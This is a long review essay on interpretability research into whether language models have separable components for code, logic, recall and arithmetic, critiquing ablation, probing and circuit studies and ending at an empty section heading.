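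The model couldn't solve a single problem without the neurons shared by all five languages. These neurons may form a general code module, or the model may need them to produce any text, including English prose. They would score highly in all five languages in either case, and Yin and colleagues tested the models only on tasks that involve code. Setting these neurons to zero while the model answers recall questions and solves deduction problems in English would show whether they are specific to code.

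### Why different methods find different neurons

Han and colleagues found that code comprehension shares neurons with other formal reasoning, while Yin and colleagues found neurons specific to Go. These results are compatible, partly because the two scoring methods measure different things.

A neuron that helps the model process Python syntax might have an activation of 3 on both programs in one of Han and colleagues' pairs, since both are in Python. If the gradient is 2, its score is (3 − 3) × 2 = 0, however important the neuron is. A second neuron with activations of 1 and 0.4 and the same gradient would score (1 − 0.4) × 2 = 1.2. Yin and colleagues' method doesn't subtract anything, so it would give the first neuron 3 × 2 = 6 and the second 1 × 2 = 2, reversing their ranking.

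Comparing nearly identical problems is a good way to find neurons that determine *which* answer the model gives, because it cancels out the effects of vocabulary, notation and length. But it also cancels out neurons that process notation. Han and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues both compare matched problems, so their methods would miss most neurons that respond to Python as such. Neither study is good evidence that code-specific neurons don't exist.

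The opposite approach is to look for neurons that are more active on code than on other text, which very easily picks up neurons that respond to notation. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Configurable Foundation Models*, sorted instructions to a model into seven categories, including coding and maths, and ranked neurons by how well their activity predicted each category. In both models tested, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the top 5% of neurons for coding were largely different from the top 5% for maths. Setting the top neurons for a category to zero generally harmed the model's predictions of text in that category more than in others. But removing the knowledge neurons from Llama, or the translation neurons from Mistral, substantially harmed predictions in every category.

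Xiao and colleagues note that the coding, maths and translation neurons were the most specialised, probably because text in these categories looks very different from ordinary English. A neuron that responds to brackets and indentation would rank highly for coding in their study but score zero in Han and colleagues' study. Finding such a neuron would provide very little evidence about where the model reasons.

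Even two activation-based methods can disagree. Yin and colleagues first tried LAPE, an existing method that selects neurons by how unevenly they activate across languages. Removing the Python neurons it found in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the Python score by only 7.7% of its original value, compared with 82.9% for those found by their own method. Removing LAPE's Java neurons slightly raised the Java score. Researchers who relied on LAPE could have concluded that the model has no neurons for particular programming languages.

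### How many groups should there be?

Whether code counts as separate can also depend on how many groups researchers look for. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted all of a model's feed-forward neurons into groups without using labels. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts at the same time, so that each group of neurons is highly active on its own group of texts. It maximises the average activation inside the groups, multiplied by a score that is higher when the groups are similar in size.

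The researchers choose the number of groups in advance. For Qwen2.5-3B, the results for code and maths were:

| Number of groups | Groups for code and maths |
|---|---|
| 5 | One group, "Math & Code" |
| 10 | "Algorithmic Programming" and "Mathematics & Physics" |
| 20 | Code divides further, into groups such as "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming" |

Whether code and maths form one module, two or several therefore depends on a setting. The groups are still informative, since code and maths, for example, stay together longer than code and creative writing do, and the same pattern appears in Han and colleagues' data. But the existence of an "Algorithmic Programming" module with ten groups isn't evidence that code is separate from maths in any absolute sense.

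Some of the separation also comes from the method itself. The algorithm assigns each neuron to exactly one group, so the groups can't overlap, and it would return ten groups even for a model with no modules. It also favors groups of similar size, so a small set like the 315 Go neurons would probably end up inside a much larger group. The group names are approximate because the researchers had a language model suggest them from the texts that activated each group most. The researchers didn't ablate any of the groups, so their results can't show whether programming depends on the programming module.

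The choice of tasks affects the answer in a similar way. Yu and colleagues took an equal number of texts from each of Xiao and colleagues' seven categories. After setting some aside for testing, they had about 1,000 examples each of code and maths, so a group could form around either. Han and colleagues' tasks include no code writing, so their clusters couldn't have revealed a group for it. If they had included tasks such as choosing the right closing bracket, these might have overlapped more with grammatical agreement than with arithmetic, which would have split code between two domains.

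It would be fairly easy to add code writing to their design. To test routine code, the specification in one pair could ask for a function that prints either each line of a file or each word. In another pair, it could ask for either the shortest route or the cheapest, which requires different methods if the problem is new to the model. Because such pairs cancel out neurons for notation, the experiment would also need a test like Yin and colleagues', in which the model writes whole programs after the ablation. Han and colleagues ran a similar test on prose. They set the top 5% of language or physical-reasoning neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B and asked it about a rubber band left in a hot car. Without the language neurons, its physics was right but its grammar was poor. Without the physical-reasoning neurons, its grammar was good but its physics was wrong. They asked only one question, but repeating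 the test with the formal-reasoning neurons and a routine programming task would directly address whether a model can write code without the neurons it uses to reason about code.

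## Can logical reasoning be removed while other abilities survive?

In Han and colleagues' data, logic belongs to the same domain as arithmetic and code comprehension. Kean and Boix-Adsera look for a finer division by asking whether logic depends on a subspace so small that removing it leaves the rest of the model almost intact. They find such a subspace for one kind of logical judgement in two models, but it is less clear that the subspace does any reasoning.

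### Searching for the smallest subspace that works

Each problem gives a rule and a fact, then draws a conclusion. The model answers 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. For the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", the four possible forms are:

| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | It is pink | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | It is not pink | No |
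| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | It is cool | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | It is not cool | Yes |

The 10,720 problems express such rules in 14 ways, including "All trains are clean" and "Rule: if P then W". About half use invented words.

The researchers' method, minimal viable subspace (MVS), looks for the lowest rank at which retention still works. At a chosen layer, it replaces each token's activation h with μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the average activation on text unrelated to any of the tasks. At rank 2, two numbers determine everything the later layers receive about a token.

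Training adjusts U to minimise KL(p ‖ p_U), averaged over prompts, while the model's weights stay fixed. Here p and p_U are the intact and altered models' predictions for the first token of the answer. The loss doesn't use the correct answers, so the best subspace reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. The researchers repeated this for a range of ranks at 15 depths in each model and measured how much of the above-chance accuracy each subspace preserved. For ablation, they replaced UUᵀ with I − UUᵀ, using the same U without further training.

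The search can miss a small subspace, so the ranks in the study are upper bounds. In Qwen3-8B, a single coordinate carries 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards, and between layers 6 and 14 the optimiser got stuck at a loss of about 0.69. This is ln 2, the loss when the intact model puts all its probability on one answer and the altered model splits its probability evenly between two. Forcing the subspace to include two fixed coordinates cut the loss at layer 6 from about 0.67 to 0.0034.

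### What the ablation spares

The smallest sufficient rank fell with depth. The main results come from a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B:

| Task | Intact accuracy | Subspace ablated | Only the subspace retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional arguments (three held-out sets, average of both models) | 97–99% | 50–51% | 96–99% |
| Factual questions with two options | 80.5% (Qwen), 85.1% (Gemma) | Largely unchanged | Substantially impaired |
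| Recognising a word from a list | 100% in both | Largely unchanged | Substantially impaired |
| One-digit multiplication | Near 100% in both | Largely unchanged | Substantially impaired |
| Multi-step deduction | 73.6% (Qwen), 98.9% (Gemma) | Disrupted | Disrupted |

Ablation also barely changed the models' predictions of ordinary text. Removing one or two of about 4,000 dimensions lowered the models' accuracy on logic problems from near-perfect to chance. The drop was equally large for problems with invented words and for wordings that the search had never used.

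The retention column is weaker evidence than it appears. When only two numbers per token are kept, the later layers lose the question, the answer options and the instructions, so nearly any other task would fail regardless of which two dimensions remained. A better comparison would run the same search on each control task. If word recognition also had a sufficient subspace of rank 1 or 2 at some middle layer, a low rank would suggest that the model had already computed an answer, rather than anything specific to logic.

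Most of the controls also need little reasoning. A model can recall one-digit products from multiplication tables. The researchers left out two-digit products, of which Qwen got only half right. The factual score averages accuracy over 59 sources, three of which test logic. If accuracy on those three fell from 80% to 50%, the average would fall by only 1.5 points. Reporting their scores separately would show whether the subspace matters for logic beyond conditional arguments.

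Two of the control tasks do require reasoning. One is PrOntoQA, a multi-step deduction task in which the model is given statements such as "All blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", then judges whether Hannah is a snick. The true cases take one to three steps. An earlier version was flawed because the queried word appeared in the premises only when the answer was "true". Qwen scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% on the corrected one. Both interventions disrupted performance on the corrected version, so multi-step deduction depends on something in the subspace and something outside it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a "core machinery for logic".

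The other task is a matrix puzzle, in which the model fills the blank cell in a grid of digits. Before ablation, Qwen scored 54.0% where chance is 50%, so ablation could hardly lower its score. Gemma scored 69.2%, which leaves some room for a drop. Neither task shows that the subspace serves reasoning in general, and only PrOntoQA in Gemma leaves much room to test whether it does.

### The reasoning or the verdict?

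A model would need a rank of about one or two to store "valid" or "invalid". Retention at layer 22 leaves all earlier computation intact, so the model may have already finished reasoning and only have to pass on the result.

The structure of the task lets a linear probe show when the model has worked out whether an argument is valid. Each argument form can be described by two coordinates. The first is 1 if the fact concerns the "if" part of the rule and −1 if it concerns the "then" part. The second is 1 if the fact affirms that part and −1 if it denies it. The valid forms are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the invalid ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe can't reliably read validity from these coordinates alone unless the model has already combined them. In Qwen, probes for validity were almost perfect by layer 21, one layer before the ablation.

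The case is weaker for Gemma, where some of the inference may happen after the ablation at layer 21. The probes became almost perfect only at layer 24, and a plot of a two-dimensional logic subspace shows clusters for the different argument forms. A rank of 1 also means one number *per token*, so later layers could still combine a number from the rule with a number from the fact.

A single direction in a model's activations can control its verdict on an argument. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, computed such a direction by subtracting the average activation on arguments a model judged invalid from the average on those it judged valid. In late layers, adding or subtracting this direction flipped almost every judgement. It had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 with a direction for judging plain statements true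 or false, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 for two unrelated judgements. The true/false direction could also flip judgements of validity, although it was computed without using any arguments. Pushing activations towards "true" doesn't make a model work through the logic again, so both directions seem to carry a general verdict.

This is another possible explanation for the PrOntoQA result. The model has to judge a statement true or false in that task, so ablation could disrupt its performance by removing a verdict that both tasks use, even if the deductions take place elsewhere.

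Kean and Boix-Adsera control well for the effect of answer labels by comparing numbers with letters. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, ablating the logic subspace reduced accuracy on factual questions to 0% when the labels were numbers but didn't change it when they were letters, so the subspace at that layer controls which digit the model writes. At layer 22, accuracy on factual questions largely survived ablation with number labels too. This rules out the digits as an explanation for the main result, but the ablation could still be removing a verdict that the model has yet to translate into a digit.

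Two additions would help to settle this:

- **Deduction without a verdict.** "If the desk is cool, it is pink. If it is warm, it is green. The desk is warm. What colour is it?" If the model still answers correctly after ablation, the subspace isn't needed for applying a rule.
- **A verdict without deduction.** The model could judge whether "Lisbon is in Portugal" is true. If ablation ruins this, the subspace carries a verdict that has little to do with logic.

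### What a code task would add

The study had no code task, so it can't show whether a model could still program without the subspace. A follow-up could test routine and algorithmic code, ablating the subspace at every token as the model writes the program. If deduction without a verdict and algorithmic code both failed while routine code survived, reasoning in prose and in code would probably share the subspace. If both kinds of code survived, the model might reason about code outside the subspace. But that result would mean very little if ablation damaged only verdicts, because writing a program doesn't require one. Deduction without a verdict should therefore be tested first.

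A short comprehension task would take less compute. The program could set `pink` to true if `cool` is true, and the model would have to state the final value of `pink`. This is modus ponens in Python, again without asking the model for a verdict.

Completing the double dissociation would also require finding a subspace for routine code, which MVS could do only with some changes. Its loss covers only the first token of the answer, which is enough when the answer is 1 or 2. For a program, the loss would have to cover every token, and the smallest sufficient rank would probably be much higher.

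### Separating reasoning from recall

Several other studies try to separate reasoning from memory. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report what looks like a textbook double dissociation. They identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active on one kind of task, then disabled them:

| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
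|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random | −2% | −2% |

There were only 30 questions of each kind, so if these are percentage points, each of the large drops amounts to four or five questions. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion leaves the other families to future work. The paper places reasoning in the deeper layers, but it lists layers 1, 2 and 18 as consistently specialised for reasoning, and its list for recall includes layers 19 and 25. Some of the reasoning questions are doubtful. One, which a model can answer from memory, states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in.

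Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the difference between a model's mean activations on questions that need reasoning and on questions that need recall. They then shifted activations along this difference, towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions, with a strength tuned on separate questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the other two. Gemma2-9B improved from 29.2% to 44.7% on one set of reasoning questions but only from 61.9% to 63.5% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

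Surface form is an obvious confound. Whole benchmarks served as examples of reasoning or recall, and mathematics problems contain far more numbers than trivia questions. GPT-4o sorted the remaining questions, which came from a single benchmark, but physics and history questions also differ in vocabulary. GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems, provides better evidence. Pushing the models away from reasoning hurt performance on the altered problems more than on the originals. Since the two sets look alike, the direction probably has something to do with working out an answer instead of remembering it.

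Hong and colleagues also found that prompts from two code-writing benchmarks fell near the boundary between reasoning and recall, and took this as a sign that programming uses both. But the prompts could also fall there because they resemble neither the reasoning prompts nor the recall prompts, just as a classifier trained on cats and dogs might put a car near its boundary.

A different approach edits the model's weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split weight matrices into components and ranked them by how sharply the loss curves along each one, averaged over a large sample of text. A component that many inputs use adds up to a high average. One that serves a single memorised passage contributes almost nothing elsewhere, so its average is low. The researchers removed low-curvature components from three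 layers of OLMo-2-7B and measured how much of the original accuracy remained:

| Task | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same working as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

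On its own, this is a single dissociation, since recall and mathematics could be easier to damage than logic. Mathematics does seem fragile. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing critical layers cut mathematics scores by 60–80%, while the largest drops in factual recall were 10–30%. Mathematics therefore declined more than recall under both kinds of damage.

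Logic and recall come closer to a full double dissociation if we combine studies. The weight edit damages recall and spares logic, while Kean and Boix-Adsera's ablation damages logic and spares recall. The same pattern holds for logic and arithmetic, with the caveat about multiplication tables. But the two results come from different models and different tests of logic, and the ablation result depends on the claim that the subspace holds more than a verdict.

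After the edit, accuracy on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science questions stayed at about 26%. Computer science behaved like logic in this respect, which is one hint about where code might fit. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and answering them is very different from writing a program.

### Separating language from arithmetic

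Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) use the most careful task design of this group in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* In five models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For each of ten tasks, the circuit was the 2.5% of connections with the highest attribution scores. They then ran one task with only another task's circuit intact, setting every other connection to its value on an altered input. A score of 0 means the model behaved as it does on the altered input, and 1 means full performance.

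The model's circuits depended more on the task than on the notation. When the model had to calculate the answer, it used similar circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". When it only had to spell out the same expression, the circuit was different. Circuits transferred poorly between arithmetic and tasks involving grammar or word meaning. They did not transfer even between two tasks about structure, finding the first operation in a sum and finding a key word in a short sentence.

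The biggest weakness is that the main experiments scored only the first token of each answer, although the researchers also ran a preliminary check on longer outputs. A model needs only the word "two" to begin spelling out "2 * 1 + 3", so this circuit may do little more than convert one digit. The grouping of tasks also varied between models. When the researchers split the tasks into two clusters, agreement between pairs of models (the adjusted Rand index) ranged from 0.294 to 1, with a mean of 0.628. They also warn that low overlap doesn't prove independence, because a few shared connections can matter a great deal.

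This is decent evidence that calculation is separate from grammar, in line with Han and colleagues' results. It is less informative about code generation, because a program needs strict syntax and often calculation or logic as well. The same design could be applied to code by having a model copy a program into another notation, predict its output, or write it from a description, and then comparing the circuits for the three tasks.

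### One workspace for many kinds of inference

All these studies look for specialised parts of a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a shared store of information. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which specialised brain processes put information in a common store that many other processes can read.

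To find such a store, they calculated how a small change to an activation at each layer affects the words a model might produce, then or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives one direction per word in the vocabulary. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in activations. The researchers call the set of such sparse combinations the J-space. (It isn't a subspace in the usual sense. There are more word directions than dimensions, so they could span the whole residual stream.)

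The contents of the J-space affect inference. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. The same entry can also affect answers to different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent.

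Other processing bypasses the J-space. After a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

The researchers then removed the ten most active word directions at each token, across a band of layers, and tested the effect on 14 tasks. In the strongest version, performance on multi-step inference fell almost to zero. Performance on analogies, translation and sonnets also dropped sharply, while multiple-choice knowledge questions, judgements of grammar and sentiment classification were nearly unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems held up better when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written text stored some of the intermediate results. *Emergent Structured Representations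 Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* also describes a shared subspace in the middle layers, and reports that removing it significantly harms inference from examples in the prompt.

On this account, the model needs no part dedicated to logic. That conflicts with the idea of core machinery for logic, but not necessarily with Kean and Boix-Adsera's results. Removing one entry from the workspace would disrupt only the tasks that need it, even though disabling the whole workspace would disrupt every task that uses it. If "valid" is an entry, removing its direction would ruin judgements of validity and spare almost everything else, as the ablation did. Specialised circuits could also do the logic and write the result to the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space, so their study leaves that possibility open.

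Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest comparing their subspace with the word directions active during the same task. If it closely matched the directions for words like "valid" and "false", that would support the whiteboard account. If it didn't match, and the model could still handle conditional arguments with the J-space removed, one-step logic would look more like a routine skill with its own pathway through the model. The comparison has to be made in a single model, because the workspace results come from Claude and the logic subspaces from Qwen and Gemma.

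The workspace account also predicts that designing a new algorithm should depend on the J-space, while routine code should be largely automatic and survive without it. The shared reasoning hypothesis predicts the same pattern, but none of the 14 tasks tested programming. Performance on sonnets and translations fell without the J-space, though neither task is a puzzle. If routine coding also got worse, the cause might be the demands of composing a long text, so the experiment would need a prose task of similar length and difficulty for comparison.

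## What is known about models while they are writing programs?

Most of the experiments described so far end in a single token, such as a digit or the word "valid", and the experimenter knows in advance which token is right. A programming problem, however, can have correct solutions with few tokens in common. One problem in the programming benchmark HumanEval asks for the sum of the odd values at even positions in a list, and both a one-line expression and a loop with a running total solve it. A wrong program can also differ from a correct one by a single character. One model's attempt at this problem looped over `range(1, len(lst), 2)`, which visits the odd positions, and changing the 1 to a 0 would have fixed it.

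The usual interpretability tools are awkward to apply while a model is writing a program. Attribution patching needs a quantity with a gradient, such as the difference between the logits of two answers. A program's test result is pass or fail, with no gradient, and is available only after the model has written perhaps 300 tokens and someone has run them. The model also reads its own output as it writes, so halfway through a program its activations reflect the code so far as well as anything it might be about to write. An early intervention therefore changes what the model reads afterwards. Because of these difficulties, most researchers have trained probes to predict whether a program will work, and only a few have tested which activations the model uses to write it.

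### Predicting success before the first token

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, recorded Qwen3-4B-Instruct's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. He then trained a logistic probe on these activations to predict whether the model's first program would pass its tests. The model solved 40.1% of the 444 LiveCodeBench problems on its first attempt. On held-out problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.881, meaning it scored a solved problem higher than an unsolved one 88% of the time.

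Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone predicted whether a problem was solved with an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco regressed length out of every coordinate, the probe still scored 0.842. This correction is more informative than the one Sahoo and colleagues used. Solved and unsolved problems overlap in length, so removing length doesn't automatically remove the information about which problems were solved.

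Difficulty is a more serious confound. The problems come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and the study doesn't control for tier. Suppose there were 100 problems in each tier and the model solved 80, 30 and 5 of them. A probe that detected only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.85. The model also had a limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt, so the probe could raise its AUROC by detecting problems that need a long answer.

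The probe reads the activation at the end of the prompt, so it can only estimate the model's chance of solving the problem. If the model samples ten programs for the same prompt and four of them work, that activation is identical for all ten, so it can't indicate which programs are correct. The estimate could come from an algorithm the model has already found, or just from recognising a familiar type of problem.

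### Correctness during and after writing

Sampling several programs per problem removes part of this difficulty. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) had three code models write ten solutions to each problem and recorded the models' activations during generation. They trained probes on problems from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks, and tested them on HumanEval. The most informative position was the last token of the whole answer in DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder, but the last token of the code in Code Llama. The first token was the least informative position in DeepSeek Coder and Code Llama and a fairly good one in Magicoder.

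By the last token, though, the model's context contains the whole program, so a probe at that point may be measuring how well the model reads code, even if the model wrote it.

Other work tests models on reading programs. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, computed a direction in a model's internal representations from pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task. Ranking programs along this direction worked better than ranking them by the probability the model gave them or by the model's stated confidence. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, a follow-up by Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), found that how well the direction works depends heavily on the examples used to compute it. They tested four models on picking the one correct program from four candidates for tasks in BigCodeBench,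 which involve libraries such as numpy. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Mean-difference directions averaged 56.7% when the training pairs came from BigCodeBench, 35.2% when they came from another benchmark, and 21.5% when they came from synthetic tasks.

The researchers suspected that irrelevant differences between the programs were adding noise, so they made pairs that differed only by a single inserted bug, such as a plus changed to a minus. The new direction identified the correct program in 83.3% of held-out pairs. But it scored 19.6%, slightly worse than guessing, on the original task of choosing among four independent attempts. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that spotting a damaged copy of a program and judging an independent attempt are different abilities.

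Neither may be quite the same as detecting correctness. A line with an inserted bug often looks out of place, for example because the edit left a variable unused, whereas a model's own failed attempts usually look natural. In the original pairs, the correct program is the benchmark's reference solution and the incorrect one comes from a language model, so the direction could partly track who wrote the program. A fairer comparison would use correct and incorrect programs written by the same model.

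### Coding agents

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) extended probing to agents, which edit a real codebase over many steps and can run tests along the way. The researchers recorded 22,714 runs by two open models on 1,231 tasks. Linear probes predicted whether the current code passed its tests (AUROC up to 0.83) and whether it failed fewer tests than at the start (AUROC up to 0.84). All runs on a given task stayed in the same data split, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50.

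Shuffling the labels shows that the probes weren't just overfitting, but progress through the task could also explain their accuracy. The code can't fail fewer tests than at the start until the agent has edited something, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting whether the agent has made an edit yet, or whether the latest test output in the agent's context was a success.

Probes also predicted the state of the program above chance up to about 25 steps ahead, which Silva and colleagues call a latent programming horizon. However, the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later. The most informative cases would be those where an edit changes the test results between the probe and the predicted step. Even there, a probe might succeed by estimating the agent's chance of solving the task, as a probe on the prompt can.

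### An answer the model can't use yet

A probe can also find information before the model can use it. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in models that predict the output of short Python programs. The task tests code comprehension rather than generation. Every answer is a single digit, which makes it possible to follow one answer through all the layers.

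They looked for two points in each run:

- **Availability** is the first layer at which a linear probe identifies the right digit from the activation at the last prompt token.
- **Readiness** is the first layer at which the probe is right and the model's own later layers can also produce the digit from that activation. To test this, the researchers copied the activation into a second run whose prompt contained the question but not the program, then let the remaining layers finish.

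In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap between the two, which the researchers call "brewing", averaged 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, it ranged from 24% to 42% of depth.

Part of the gap comes from the tests themselves. The probe is trained on labelled examples to find the digit, while the later layers get no training in reading a transplanted activation. They might also have used the activation successfully in the original run, where they could still look back at the program. A probe that guesses among ten digits at five layers has a 41% chance of being right at least once if the guesses are independent, which would make the digit seem available earlier than it is. Chen and colleagues partly address this by requiring two or three correct layers in a row, and their main findings hold up.

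Interventions also support the distinction. When activations were moved into a neutral prompt and the model could choose any token, it produced the right digit 3–18% of the time just before readiness and 20–44% of the time at readiness, depending on the type of program. In some failed runs, the answer became usable but was lost in later layers. Adding the earlier activation back at a later layer corrected an average of 47.8% of these failures.

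A program's notation affected the delay. The researchers compared `for` loops with programs that wrote out the same updates line by line. The answer became decodable at about the same depth in both, but it more often failed to become usable in the written-out programs. For programs with two interacting variables, copying the feed-forward outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the written-out run closed 82.6% of the gap in support for the right answer and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Outputs from a random program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none. A probe can therefore give similar results for two notations that the model handles differently in its last few layers.

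Similarly, a probe might recover the right algorithm from a model that then writes code implementing the wrong one.

### Planning for a later token

When a model writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, the comma after `marks` only makes sense if a sorting rule is coming. The model may have represented the rule before writing the comma, or it may have written the comma as a likely next token and then continued from there.

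Being able to decode a later token doesn't show that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, though the task needs no planning. Similarly, a probe that predicts a closing bracket from an opening one provides little evidence of planning. They propose that, for a model to be planning, an internal representation of the later token must cause the model both to produce that token and to write a context that leads up to it. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a representation of "accountant" should make the model write "an" instead of "a". In Qwen3-14B, features for the planned word did contribute to the choice of "an", and suppressing them made "an" less likely.

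A probe can predict a model's later output from an activation that has almost no effect on that output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets, in which the first line determines the rhyme for the second. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models still relied on the last word of the first line.

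The evidence for planning in code comes from Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They examined 60 MBPP problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solved correctly. For a given next token, they first used sparse autoencoders to find the features that contributed to it. Then they applied two tests, similar to Hanna and Ameisen's conditions:

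1. The feature's direction must strongly promote some token that the model writes later.
2. Subtracting this direction from the residual stream at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the program.

A feature counted as improvisation if it promoted a later token but mattered only immediately before the model wrote that token. The model planned in 13 of the 60 problems and improvised in 11. The other 36 got neither label, including ambiguous cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense.

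In one of the planning cases, the model has to build the largest possible number from a list of digits. It starts by writing `digits`, and a feature that is already active promotes `sort`. Suppressing that feature makes the model begin with `max_num =` instead, and it never sorts the digits and fails the tests. The model seems to choose its method slightly ahead of time.

An intervention could pass the second test even if it had nothing to do with a plan. In the sorting example, suppressing a feature for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. This left out the sorting rule, and with it the "1". Any other intervention that replaced the comma could have the same result. Subtracting random directions strongly enough to change the comma would show how often this happens.

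Another example can't be a plan. The model computes a tetrahedral number with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the researchers trace a plan for the "2" back to a feature on the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" comes before the prompt says what to find, and a token's activation can't depend on later tokens. The feature would therefore have the same value for any problem with the same opening words, so it can't represent this formula in advance, although suppressing it may disrupt something the formula needs.

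The researchers also ran the base model, without instruction tuning, on the 24 labelled problems. It solved all 11 of the improvised ones but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If planning made no difference, there would be only about a 1.3% chance that all six failures were on planned problems. But the planned problems may simply be harder. Nainani and colleagues found signs of planning in the base model too, sometimes towards the wrong token, and concluded that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

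Planning of this kind spans a few tokens of a short function. It could reflect a choice of algorithm, or just familiarity with a common Python phrase, since `sorted` is often followed by `key=lambda`. Testing whether the `sort` feature is also active when the model explains in English how to build the largest number would help show whether reasoning and code generation are separate. If suppressing the feature changed both the explanation and the program, they would share at least that part of the method.

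### The structure of a computation

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, studied how features influence one another while a model writes a line of code. They used transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input. With these they built attribution graphs, in which each node is a feature and each link shows how much one feature contributes to another, with the attention patterns held fixed. They summarized each graph with statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they are connected, and used a classifier based on decision trees to predict from these statistics whether the line was correct.

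The model was Gemma-2-2B-it, writing solutions to MBPP problems in Python, Java and C++. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of languages:

| | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Python | 0.799 | 0.622 | 0.571 |
| Trained on Java | 0.554 | 0.681 | 0.593 |
| Trained on C++ | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.722 |

The model's confidence in its tokens predicted errors much less well, with scores of 0.51 to 0.56. He and colleagues take the results as evidence that some signs of error are universal across programming languages. The scores for training on one language and testing on another hardly support this, since several are close to chance. Most of what the classifier learned seems to be specific to one language.

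Another weakness is that GPT-4o judged whether each line was correct, so a line labeled "correct" may still belong to a program that fails its tests. Mistakes are also more common in some kinds of line, such as boundary conditions, than in others, such as `import` statements, and the graphs for these lines probably differ for reasons unrelated to correctness. Comparing correct and incorrect versions of the same line would remove this confound.

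The study's causal evidence is a worked example. The model made a common mistake in binary search, writing `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`. Setting one middle-layer feature to zero corrected the line, and the rest of the program then worked. The study reports that boosting other features also fixed some errors, but a few successes don't show how often such repairs work or how often they break correct code.

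### Giving the plan to another model

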